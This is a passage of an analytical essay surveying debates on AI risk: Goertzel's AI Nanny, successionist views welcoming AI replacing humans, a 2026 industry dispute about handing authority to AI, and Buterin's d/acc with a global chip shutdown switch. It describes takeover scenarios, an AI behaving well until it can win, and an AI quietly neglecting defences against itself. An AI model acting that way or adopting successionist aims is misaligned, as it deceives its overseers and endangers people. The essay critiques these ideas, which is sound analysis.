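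The Singularity Institute conceded part of Goertzel's complaint. In their 2012 debate, Muehlhauser agreed with him that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for the Scary Idea, and said he was working on one. Goertzel recalled that when he asked Anna Salamon, a speaker from the institute, to justify the idea to a class he taught, she said a random mind would almost certainly be unfriendly. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind, and she then argued instead that even a small risk called for great care. Those are very different claims, and he was right to object. He said he would stop his work if someone gave him a good argument that it would probably destroy humanity.

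### What he added in 2025

Replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Goertzel repeated that people won't pick an AGI at random but will start it off with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. By then this objection was much weaker, because Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about training, not random minds. They argue that a developer who sincerely wants a kind AI could still end up with one that behaves kindly only while it is weak.

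Most of the new material in the reply is about how people should build AGI. Goertzel is developing a system called Hyperon, which he says his team is designing for self-understanding, deep reflection and moral agency. He thinks language models lack the structure that human-level AGI needs, and that a system trained only to predict text or make a profit is less likely to do good. A reader reminded him that the book is about current techniques, so its arguments may hardly apply to Hyperon if the system is different enough. But Goertzel would then need to reach AGI before the companies that train large neural networks, and success with Hyperon wouldn't make their systems safer.

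He also wants decentralised development, through the SingularityNET and ASI Alliance platforms. He argues that an AGI is much less likely to pursue one narrow, destructive goal if thousands or millions of people contribute to it and govern it. He compares this to open-source software, which is often safer than closed software. He worries that alarm about AGI will drive its development underground or put a small elite in charge.

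Open-source software becomes safer partly because people find and fix faults after its release. They might not be able to do this with an AGI that could copy itself and resist correction. Open development would also give AGI to the "nasty humans" Goertzel worried about in 2010, when he said that their using early AGIs for destruction troubled him far more than a hard takeoff. It does address the fear that a single owner would control AGI, but each additional developer adds to the chance that someone will build a dangerous system.

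Goertzel worries more about the years between early AGI and superintelligence. If jobs disappear quickly in countries that can't afford a basic income, he expects terrorism and fascist crackdowns, and he thinks an AGI developed in those conditions might turn out badly.

### Whether intelligence brings compassion

Goertzel accepts that an extremely intelligent mind could in theory have extremely stupid values, but he thinks this rarely happens in practice. He says that mammals are more intelligent and emotionally warmer than reptiles, and that humans, who are more intelligent still, can empathise with more kinds of creature. In 2010 he was no more confident that intelligence and good values tend to go together than he was of the opposite.

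The orthogonality thesis doesn't refute him, because it is about which minds are possible and his claim is about which are likely. But his evidence is weak. Mammals feed their young and many live in groups, which explains their warmth at least as well as intelligence does. Octopuses are also intelligent, but most live alone and some eat each other. And if intelligence does widen compassion in humans, it probably does so by extending feelings that had already evolved, which an AI might not have.

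Bostrom had warned against this kind of reasoning in the 1998 discussion of Vinge. He wrote that if clever minds tend to adopt "worthy" goals, this is at most a law of human psychology, and a superintelligence need not have a human psychology. It might care only about turning the universe into park benches. Like Goertzel, he found it hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build such a thing. Yudkowsky later explained, in his argument about training, how someone could build one without choosing to.

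Goertzel argued to Muehlhauser that pursuing an explicit goal takes a lot of computing power, so a real intelligent system would also rely on processes that don't aim at its goal. As the system interacted with the world, he said, it might drift away from a goal as stupid as filling the universe with images of Mickey Mouse. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this. If he is right, a system might also drift away from a kind goal.

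### Whether raising it well is enough

Goertzel ends his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares by saying that the most important work is to raise humanity's "AGI mind children" well. He told Muehlhauser that teaching an AGI would matter as much as programming it. Human parents have an advantage because a child's brain evolved to learn from its family and want their approval. A crocodile raised in the same house would learn when to expect food, but it wouldn't want the family's approval. An AGI could be more like the child or the crocodile, depending on how its makers build it, and a loving upbringing can't make up for the wrong design.

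Yudkowsky made a similar point in the January 2026 debate. He said people can tell whether they have made a friendly human smarter, but they can't tell from "making a little baby AI say the right things today" whether it will still be on their side when it is vastly smarter than they are. Another reader of Goertzel's reply, who mostly agreed with it, correctly observed that parents can't be completely sure about human children either, but no single badly raised child has been able to kill everyone.

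Goertzel can answer that Hyperon will have the right kind of brain. That would address the worry about training, but it relies on the system's design rather than its upbringing. He would need to show that people can read the system's goals and that those goals stay the same as it learns. He says his approach guarantees nothing.

### The AI Nanny

Goertzel (2011) also made a proposal that sounds very unlike decentralised development. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* suggested building an AI about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, and putting it in charge of the planet for a while. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. It would stop people from developing technologies that threatened its work, and help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Its makers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its own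 goals, quickly increasing its own intelligence, or doing things that a strong majority of humans opposed. It would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel argued that nobody can halt technology, that mass destruction keeps getting cheaper and easier, and that humans are increasingly unable to watch for it. He thought an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely launch a full singularity. The Nanny would limit the singularity to More's "surge" while people worked out what they wanted. Goertzel hates bosses and bureaucracies, and said much of his personality rebelled against the idea, but he thought a Nanny might be necessary, as government is. In a 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also considered a Nanny that would prevent the singularity forever.

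Muehlhauser and Salamon objected that making a safe Nanny AI would mean solving most of the problems of making any friendly AI, according to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*. Goertzel replied that the Nanny wouldn't need to rewrite itself radically, so its makers could avoid the hard problem of keeping its goals stable through such changes. This makes the task easier, but they would still have to give it the right goals before it took control. Goertzel wanted the Nanny to stay open to the suggestion that it had misunderstood its goals, and admitted that it might misunderstand that instruction too. He also wanted people to become familiar with such a system before giving it much power.

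The plan closely resembles Yudkowsky's old pivotal act and has the same flaw, which is that an AI strong enough to police the world could also take it over. It is also hard to reconcile with Goertzel's other views. When people asked why the Nanny wouldn't turn selfish, he told them not to anthropomorphise, since an AI designed to pursue certain goals would have no automatic tendency to change them. Yet he expects an AI with a Mickey Mouse goal to drift away from it. The Nanny's limits on self-modification might explain some of the difference, but then an unkind AI with similar limits would stay unkind.

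A Nanny would also keep the world under permanent surveillance by one machine, which is very close to what Max More fears from a ban. Goertzel conceded that installing a Nanny would require either cooperation between the most powerful governments or one group acting without permission. He left the Nanny out of his 2025 reply.

### Kurzweil and merging with AI

Ray Kurzweil expects humans and AI to merge, so he doesn't expect a contest between them. In his 2002 exchange with More, he said people would enhance themselves through an intimate connection with technology, and so would understand changes that today's humans couldn't follow. He thinks halting progress is essentially impossible. He argues that two world wars and the Great Depression hardly slowed it, and he compares ethical and legal obstacles to stones in a river.

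In *So what is the singularity?*, Kurzweil predicts that the non-biological intelligence created in 2045, his date for the singularity, will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. This is a problem for his proposal that humans merge with machines, because if the machine part of a merged mind were anything like that much more powerful than the human part, it would presumably decide almost everything the mind did. Goertzel reports that his friend Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher, calls merging largely a delusion for this reason. De Garis calculates that a grain of sand could in principle compute far more than the whole human race, so the human part of any hybrid would soon be irrelevant.

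Yudkowsky is sceptical too, although he has some hope for making humans smarter. These positions are consistent because people who know an enhanced human can watch for changes in that person's motives, whereas nobody can read the aims of a present-day AI, so it would have to be safe before anyone merged with it. In the January debate, Yudkowsky preferred the idea of a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads who would modify one of their number, observe the result and proceed carefully from there. Kurzweil's merger would be gradual, which might let people notice problems, but AI companies won't wait for human brains to catch up.

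### The debate of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Vita-More's Human+ AI Project held an unmoderated online discussion between Vita-More, More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky, all veterans of the Extropians' list. In opening remarks, Kurzweil predicted that people would come to treat AI as conscious whether or not science could prove that it was. Giulio Prisco, a firmly pro-AI transhumanist, described the event in Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026).

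Vita-More told the others that they were all good people who had known each other for decades, and added, "We're not aligned." Prisco concluded from this that people shouldn't aim for total alignment with AI, because some misalignment will always remain. Vita-More called for "bilateral alignment", in which humans and AIs adjust to each other. She argued that AIs already express preferences, and that this may be enough for people to owe them some consideration. She compared this to trade, where people stop dealing with a partner who takes every penny.

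Old friends who disagree about AI still don't want to kill each other, and Yudkowsky would be delighted with an AI misaligned only to that extent. Another weakness of the comparison with trade is that a greedy trader loses customers because they can go elsewhere, but a superintelligence might not need human customers. Vita-More's proposal makes more sense for AIs that still depend on people.

She also objects that Yudkowsky turns a possibility into a certainty with metaphors such as the paperclip maximiser, which assume that an AI has one rigid goal. In a related objection, More asked why AIs with different origins and training would all turn against humans, and why they wouldn't make trade-offs or stop once they had enough. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to you, would treat you much as an AI with one goal would. Bill Gates wants many things, he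 said, but he won't give you a billion dollars. This answers the point about rigid goals well, but it is a weaker reply to More's question about stopping, since an AI that was easily satisfied might leave plenty for everyone else.

Sandberg thought that several layers of imperfect protection might be good enough. He also drew a more hopeful lesson from Yudkowsky's favourite precedent, natural selection's loss of control over humans. The result was much richer than gene-copying, and Sandberg suggested that an AI that escaped its makers' intentions could turn out richer too. Yudkowsky replied that nature is also horrifying, and that he didn't want to bet on a blind process.

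When Vita-More asked about countries that break an AI treaty, Yudkowsky imagined the United States and China bombing North Korea's data centres with conventional weapons. Prisco reports that Yudkowsky would call even a conventional war a success if humanity survived it. More kept returning to the people who will die of ageing without AGI. As Yudkowsky said, "I think we have factual predictive differences here, not value differences." He expects AGI to kill the people More wants to save, whereas More expects a ban to let them die needlessly.

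More also complained that chatbots flatter users by telling them how brilliant their questions are. This is a small example of the problem with training, because developers reward answers that people like, and people like flattery. More didn't present it as evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

The two sides may have been closer than their slogans suggest on whether to halt some AI development. When Max More asked whether Yudkowsky's prediction applied only to today's methods, Yudkowsky said it applied to any "black box", meaning a system whose workings people can't inspect. Some of the other transhumanists expected real AGI to be a transparent "white box", as Goertzel hopes Hyperon will be, so they could support a halt to ever larger black boxes without giving up much. Yudkowsky would still oppose building white-box AGI. He said that watching how people handled black-box AI had made him more pessimistic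 about white-box AI too, and that he wouldn't trust the people now in charge of AI safety to align even a fully transparent system.

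## Writers who accept or welcome AI successors

More and Yudkowsky both want today's people to survive. Successionists, who would accept or welcome AI replacing humanity, think the future could go well even if humans no longer ran it or no longer existed. They don't always say which of these outcomes they mean, though someone might welcome machines governing a world where humans lived in comfort and still be horrified by extinction.

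They also disagree about why AI should succeed humans. Some, like Hanson, regard AIs as humanity's descendants. Others think an AI could be so much greater than a human that creating it is worth the danger, or that intelligent machines are the next step in a process that began with the first living cells.

### Machines as children

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted a "postbiological" world with the human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and he saw no reason for gloom about it. *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a critical essay in Truthdig, names the AI researcher Richard Sutton as another proponent of this view.

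Moravec's practical plan is gentler than the word "usurped" suggests. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) expected robots to reason like humans by about 2040. In his scenario, voters lower the retirement age "towards birth" as robots take people's jobs, until nearly everyone lives on a pension funded by taxes on robot companies. The companies cannot vote. Their makers build human rights and competition law into the machines' motives so that the companies don't want to cheat, and law-abiding companies suppress any that go wrong. People may become powerful machines, but those who do give up their pension, their vote and the right to live on Earth, and receive enough money to settle in space.

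For the humans on Earth, this is barely succession. But it depends on makers being able to give superhuman machines whatever motives they like, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to do that. The protection also weakens in space. Moravec expects companies stranded there to rewrite themselves until their built-in laws lose force, and to develop faster than anything on Earth. He thinks their neighbours will probably eat those that fall behind. He suggests that Earth's companies could defend the planet, but their economy would be developing more slowly than the one in space.

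He hopes that reputation will keep the space-dwellers decent, because immortal beings with long memories gain from being trustworthy. That gives them a reason to keep promises to useful partners, but retired humans might not be useful. Hal Finney (1997) noticed the problem on the Extropians' list, writing in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* that Moravec himself had suggested the machines in space would leave Earth alone only for a time.

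Giulio Prisco, who reported on the January 2026 debate, prefers to call AIs his grandchildren. In *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025), a review for Mindplex, he wrote that something smarter will eventually replace today's humanity and that building it is our "cosmic destiny and duty". He thinks the real choice is whether to extend our compassion to these successors.

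Prisco agrees with Yudkowsky that nobody can align a superintelligence, since it will do what it wants. He expects it to want many things, and he thinks a mind with wider interests than ours will have room for compassion. But humans have room for compassion too, and have still driven many species to extinction. Prisco doesn't want people to die suddenly and accepts that they might, but he compares this to the risk of meeting a gunman when he goes out. He acknowledges that a lone gunman can't kill everyone, but adds that a terrorist with an engineered plague could, and that a superintelligence might catch the terrorist. Catching the terrorist would be a real benefit, but it doesn't make the risk from a superintelligence small.

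Prisco advises building AI and rejecting a moratorium. He thinks a ban would be unenforceable because one clever person could make a breakthrough with a single chip or none. He also thinks it would leave AI in the hands of outlaws.

### De Garis and the "artilect war"

Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who built artificial brains in China, bases his case for AI on its greatness. He calls a godlike machine an "artilect", short for "artificial intellect". *The Artilect War* divides future humanity into three camps. Cosmists want to build artilects, Terrans want to prevent it, and Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding machinery to their own brains.

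He estimates their greatness by calculating their processing speed. A brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with some 10,000 connections that carry about ten signals a second, for a total of 10^16 bits a second. A handheld device that stored one bit on every atom could process about 10^40 bits a second, a trillion trillion times as many. He expected this density by about 2020, but no such device exists. He admits that speed alone doesn't produce intelligence. Speed also doesn't show that the machine's existence is worth more than ours.

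The Cosmists Hugo de Garis describes value artilects, or artificial intellects, for what they could understand and do in a universe where human concerns look trivial. They think nobody can stop the development of artilects, because people are curious by nature, because artificial brains will become the world's largest industry, and because neither China nor the United States can let the other get ahead in robot soldiers. The Terrans, who oppose building artilects, reply that Cosmists are gambling with everyone's lives. De Garis expects the Terrans to attack before artilects grow too strong, and he expects the Cosmists to be ready for them.

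He predicts that the war will kill billions. He bases this on a graph of deaths in major wars, which rises from one million in the Napoleonic Wars to between 50 and 100 million in the Second World War. He extends the graph to the late twenty-first century. A few wars are not nearly enough to establish a trend, and no later war has killed as many people as the Second World War.

De Garis is less of an advocate than his vocabulary suggests. He describes himself as highly ambivalent, and in 2000 he said that he feared for his grandchildren. When he asks audiences whether humanity should build artilects (godlike machines) despite the risk that they might wipe it out, between 40% and 60% usually say yes. People who attend his talks aren't a representative sample of humanity, but the result suggests that succession can appeal to people outside a small circle of theorists. He proposed that philosophers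 found a field of "artilect ethics", and meanwhile he continued to build artificial brains.

### The "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement for faster technological progress. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted anonymously as Beff Jezos until Forbes named him, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. He runs Extropic, a company that raised $14.1 million to build a new kind of AI hardware.

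Verdon and a pseudonymous co-author, bayeslord, set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start with dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter with energy flowing through it tends to rearrange itself to absorb and use up more of that energy. They conclude that the universe strongly favours futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). They say life does this by copying itself, intelligence by finding new resources, and markets by moving resources to the companies that use them best. They therefore call capitalism a form of intelligence.

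They credit that idea to the British philosopher Nick Land, who wrote accelerationism's founding text. Land's writing is much bleaker than theirs. He describes capital and technology as a single process that uses humans and will leave them behind, and he doesn't judge it by what it does for people. He proposes little because he doesn't think anyone can steer it.

Verdon is more cheerful, and wants civilisation to follow the "will of the universe" by growing, getting smarter and spreading to the stars. He values intelligence and consciousness, and has "no particular allegiance" to biology. His programme is to let markets find uses for each new technology and to oppose heavy regulation. He and bayeslord argue that regulators work from simple models of a chaotic world, and that a population adapts faster when its members vary more. Regulators do make mistakes because their models are simple,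 but variation helps a population adapt only if the population survives its experiments.

The physics doesn't establish what we should value either. A forest fire turns usable energy into entropy very efficiently, but that isn't a reason to start one. It is also odd to campaign for an outcome that the laws of physics already strongly favour.

Many accelerationists would deny that they want to replace anyone. Verdon and bayeslord say that only "parts of" the movement are post-humanist, and the consciousness they want to move into machines could belong to uploaded people. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that humans will always be the masters of technology. Prisco reports in *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), on his site Turing Church, that Verdon says anyone can adapt e/acc to their own views, as Vitalik Buterin has with a version that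 favours defensive technology. Prisco found no reason not to join, though he still wants humans to settle the solar system this century.

These denials seem sincere, and wanting faster technology is different from wanting humans gone. But a movement that opposes almost every means of slowing AI down needs some other reason to expect humans to stay in charge, and Andreessen only predicts that they will.

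### Whether the successor would matter

An AI could outcompete humans without being conscious, and a galaxy full of brilliant machines that experience nothing might be worth no more than a galaxy full of rocks. At an event Prisco hosted in December 2025, David Pearce, the philosopher who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, argued that present AI designs can't combine their separate processes into one experience. According to Turing Church's *Terasem Colloquium, December 14, 2025* (2025), he thinks machines could not be conscious without new physics. Prisco told the same audience to see future AIs as human persons.

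Verdon and bayeslord answer that conscious intelligences would outcompete unconscious "zombie" ones, because consciousness appears naturally once intelligence becomes complex enough. They offer no evidence for this. Competition favours systems for what they do, so an unconscious system that could do the same work with fewer resources would have the advantage. Pearce's theory is also far from established, so nobody knows whether AI successors would have experiences. Even a conscious AI might have no goal except making paperclips.

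Successionists often reply that it is bigotry to prefer humans just because they are made of flesh. They have a point, since a conscious AI would presumably have some claim to decent treatment. But humans and AIs can both have rights, so treating AIs well might mean sharing the world with them, and it gives humans no reason to die out.

### Inevitability and consent

A reader replied to Verdon's notes with a satirical story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer, explaining that the universe wills her death so that the nutrients in her body can feed younger living things. The doctor infers what ought to happen from what tends to happen, which is also the weakest step in Verdon's argument.

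Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil make a more careful argument, which doesn't depend on succession being good. They argue that people can only choose between hastening the AI revolution themselves and waiting for others to start it. If they are right, resistance may be wasted effort. But people can still care about when and how an inevitable event happens, just as it matters a great deal whether someone dies at nine or ninety.

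Most people alive have never agreed to give way to machines. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks that most people want their own children to inherit the future, and that successionists could therefore succeed only by force or trickery. He adds in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that people today have no right to choose extinction for everyone who might live later.

Sutton answers that parents guide their children and then let them become their own beings, and he expects the same with AI. Verdon and bayeslord say that humans would never have evolved if earlier species had feared their own offshoots. Neither reply justifies killing anyone. Parents who let their children become independent don't agree to be killed by them, and our being glad to exist doesn't show that earlier species should have welcomed us at their own expense.

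Still, no generation has had a veto over its successors. If people gradually chose to upload themselves, or left much of their property to AIs they loved, humanity might dwindle without anyone being forced or deceived. The consent objection is much weaker against that kind of change than against a sudden takeover, where it is overwhelming. Kulveit accepts that a wiser future humanity might choose to hand over to AIs. He complains that successionists defend this modest possibility when challenged, then write as if it justified whatever AI companies happen to build first.

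### Why the idea spreads

Most of Kulveit's essay is about why people believe in succession, whether or not that belief is right. He argues that people who build AI are under mental strain because they know the arguments that it could kill everyone, yet they are speeding it up and want to think of themselves as good. They may also grieve over becoming obsolete or fear ending up on the losing side of history. An ideology that portrays the builders as heroes and the outcome as good would remove the strain, so he expects one to spread.

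Kulveit argues that people can build a case for AI successors from ideas already in circulation, such as disgust at human cruelty, the comparison of AIs to children, and opposition to prejudice. He quotes Daniel Faggella, who wants a successor that is "above man as man is above rodents". Kulveit thinks AI systems may also spread these ideas, because a chatbot that claims to be conscious can win people's protection and money.

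This is a plausible account of why the view might appeal to people at AI companies, but Kulveit has no figures on how many hold it. He says that people building AI more often tell themselves that the risk is low or that it is better for the good guys to build it first. A similar account could explain the appeal of his own side's view, since people who warn of extinction can also see themselves as heroes. He avoids the worst misuse of the argument by saying that it doesn't show successionism to be false, and he puts his objections to the view itself in an appendix.

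He advises being suspicious of any elegant answer that makes you feel heroic. He also tells opponents of succession not to rely on claims that AI is incapable or can't possibly have moral standing, because better AI may discredit both. He would rather they point out how much wiser humans could still become. One reader turned his counter-arguments into slogans, such as "IQ before AI", then felt uneasy about making ammunition for the debate.

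### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November 2026, the news site Axios reported that many people at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, think humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, who said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. The claim is about who makes decisions, and none of her sources described a wish for AI to replace humans.

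Mills also quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, Amodei had described a possible economy in which AI systems give people resources based on what the systems think makes sense to reward, perhaps using principles derived from human values. Mills noted that Amodei had also said humans should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

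An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*.

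Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting AI complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026). He also thought people might need to limit how independently AI builds the next AI. Axios stood by its report, according to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

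Most of those remarks fit his distinction, since an AI that drives a car isn't governing anyone. The essay's imagined economy is harder to place, even if Amodei was only describing a possibility, because deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do.

Amodei's rivals had publicly taken the opposite side, though Mills notes they hadn't named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual one a "terrible idea", the same words Amodei used. Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, agreed with him about the slogans. All these companies sell AI that does more and more work unsupervised and have a commercial reason to sound reassuring, so their statements are weak evidence of what they will do.

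In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will come to run companies and governments. He said people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball despises the idea. He pointed out that people who held it five or ten years ago would have expected AI as capable as today's to cause far more unemployment.

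That is a fair point against their timing, but it has little bearing on AI much more capable than today's. Ball, who published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026) and stressed that the views were his own, told his audience that he could be proved wrong if companies run entirely by AI begin to beat those run by people. In that case, he said, many basic principles of liberalism may have to be abandoned.

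## Buterin, Sandberg and Drexler: build defences and spread power

Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ether, shares the accelerationists' enthusiasm for technology but thinks AI could kill everyone. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people and to be much more careful with those that could destroy them. Anders Sandberg and Eric Drexler, who worked at the Oxford institute, also want safety to come from many safeguards and many centres of power. None of the three puts his main hope in a ban, or in one company building a trustworthy superintelligence before anyone else.

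### Attack, defence and freedom

Buterin wrote *My techno-optimism* (2023) in reply to Andreessen's manifesto. He agrees that delaying technology usually does great harm, but he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit won't by itself produce the right direction. He calls his alternative "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

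Buterin starts from how hard it is to defend against an attack. Where attack is easy, people fight until the strongest takes over or accept a ruler who promises to protect them. Easy defence lets them leave each other alone safely. Buterin's example is Switzerland, where mountains helped protect a system that gives the cantons much of the power and settles major questions by referendum. Mountains have also sheltered warlords, so easy defence may help free government but does not guarantee it.

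AI could also free rulers from relying on other people to enforce their power. A dictator now needs officials to watch people and soldiers to shoot them, and soldiers sometimes refuse. Buterin fears that a regime with robot soldiers and AI surveillance might last forever. He therefore distrusts any plan that relies on a small group to use enormous power well. Both Yudkowsky's old pivotal act and Goertzel's AI Nanny are plans of this kind.

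Buterin doesn't think spreading AI around is enough. In *d/acc* (2025), he wrote that where attack is easy, decentralisation leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody taking permanent control by posing as a protector. Goertzel's decentralised AGI has this weakness.

### What he would build

Buterin's most developed examples are in biology. He wants buildings with filtered air and ultraviolet lamps that kill germs, which protect people without anyone having to order them to stay at home. He also wants sewage monitoring that detects an outbreak early, and open-source vaccines that local laboratories can make. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a windfall of Shiba Inu coins in 2021, pays for such projects and requires them to be open source.

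For computers, Buterin favours software that isolates programs from each other, and zero-knowledge proofs, cryptography that lets you prove a fact without revealing anything else. For example, you could prove that you are a citizen of a country without showing which citizen you are. For public debate, he likes prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen, and Community Notes, Twitter's fact-checking system, because it prioritises notes that users from across the political spectrum approve.

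Some tools help both attackers and defenders, such as an AI that finds software bugs. Buterin thinks the company that writes the software will eventually benefit more, because it can find and fix the bugs before release. In May 2026, he argued that AI would improve security by helping programmers prove mathematically that their code does what they intend, according to Bankless' *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer*.

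The break-ins by AI agents that year don't refute him, since he expected attackers to do well at first. But the transition could be rough. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes US agencies and eight technology companies urging a rapid move to cryptography that quantum computers can't break. Much of d/acc depends on cryptography, so its supporters may have to replace some defences while they are still building others.

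### A switch for the world's AI chips

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people in AI safety, who said his defences might take half a century to build, while superintelligence might be about six years away. In *d/acc* he answered with two ways to slow AI down.

Buterin would begin with legal liability, as Hanson would, but he would also hold owners liable if an AI hijacked their equipment to cause a disaster. A laboratory that could be sued for this would have a strong reason to secure its machines. The victim of a break-in is often the only one who could have prevented it, though punishing the victim seems harsh.

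If liability wasn't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Every new industrial AI chip would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep working, and at least one of those bodies would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could keep their own military's chips running while shutting off everyone else's. This matters to him because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI disaster, and governments usually exempt them from safety rules.

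MIRI's treaty would forbid large training runs from the start, but Buterin's chips would run normally until an emergency. His plan would therefore restrict AI much less if no emergency comes. But it requires somebody to recognise an emergency in time, and Yudkowsky expects a dangerous AI to behave well until it can win. Any one of the three bodies could also stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, which gives each of them a lot of power even though Buterin opposes centralisation. Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, because a job that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years.

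### His objections to AI 2027

In one ending of AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, an AI called Consensus-1 silently infects almost everyone in 2030 and then triggers the disease with a chemical spray. Buterin replied in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the story gives the leading AI godlike powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly unchanged. Yet in the same story, medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the leading AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second-best AI can put sensors and air filters in buildings.

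Buterin estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate testing threefold, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an eighteenfold reduction, which would just about stop measles, since someone with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. But his overall estimate ranges from a tenfold to a twentyfold reduction, and tenfold wouldn't be enough. An engineered disease might also spread more easily than measles.

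Buterin doesn't claim that humans would win a biological war against an AI. He hopes that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI from attacking when it already had a powerful position to lose. For that, he says, three things must be true:

- Local authorities run physical security, and Consensus-1 doesn't control them all.
- Consensus-1 can't hack everyone's defences at once.
- Consensus-1 doesn't control information so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves.

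Buterin wants people to have a loyal AI on their own devices to help them resist persuasion. Someone facing a superhuman persuader would then have an adviser only slightly less intelligent than the persuader. He admits that giving everyone such an adviser would take too long if AI advances quickly, but thinks politicians, officials and key programmers could have one much sooner.

Buterin still wants to slow superintelligence down, preferably through a treaty on advanced hardware. He mainly disagrees with people who want a well-meaning company or country to win the race, because a large lead would leave everyone else unable to resist if the winner's AI went wrong.

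### Who would make the defences

In the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) replied that nobody in this ending has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the personal advisers would be misaligned too. He also expects the leading AIs to do most of the inventing, so they could visibly pursue many defensive projects while neglecting the few that might stop them.

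Tom Davidson, another participant, thought people might notice. A company's staff could ask human experts for their fifty best ideas for defence and compare them with the AI's list. If the AI had missed something obvious, that would be evidence against it. Kokotajlo doubted that the staff would ever agree on what the omission meant, since experts disagree about priorities even when nobody is cheating. He conceded that this would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and made defence a priority.

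Yudkowsky, who said he hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before chatbots began to cause it. This is a good objection to the idea that defence will stay ahead. Buterin's examples of success, such as cleaner air after the London smog of 1952, are also mostly of people repairing damage, which nobody could do after extinction.

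Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that it is dangerous to build one dominant AI and assume it is aligned, and he wants international regulation. But he doesn't accept, as a general rule, Buterin's advice to "armor the sheep" and hunt wolves less. He argues that police hunt murderers because people can't go through life in body armour, and he thinks the most powerful AIs similarly have to be trustworthy.

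How far ahead the leader is matters a great deal here. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that steady exponential growth preserves the ratio between two powers, while faster growth widens it. An AI that is always a year ahead of another is twice as capable if ability doubles every year, but about four thousand times as capable if ability doubles every month. With a gap that large, the second-best AI may not be much help.

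### Against letting the good companies win

Buterin took his argument further in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), which argues against Scott Alexander, whom he calls one of his heroes. "SURA" stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the idea that people at AI companies who think their work could end the world should resign and say so publicly. Alexander opposes this because he wants to preserve a "Plan C", in which the most safety-minded companies build dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safe.

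Buterin thinks Plan C is functionally the same as a cruder nationalist plan to beat everyone else. In EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he argues that if several companies adopted it, each might see the others as a threat. He prefers international oversight, distributed defences and publicly available models. Such models would reduce a closed company's lead, but nobody can recall them if they prove dangerous.

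Alexander replied that Plan C isn't his first choice. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as preferring a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments, or failing that, a pause among the safety-minded companies. So the two men mainly disagree about what to do if negotiations fail. Someone who expects the least careful company to win otherwise has a reason to support Plan C, but each company can believe that its rivals are the careless ones.

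### Sandberg's approximate safety

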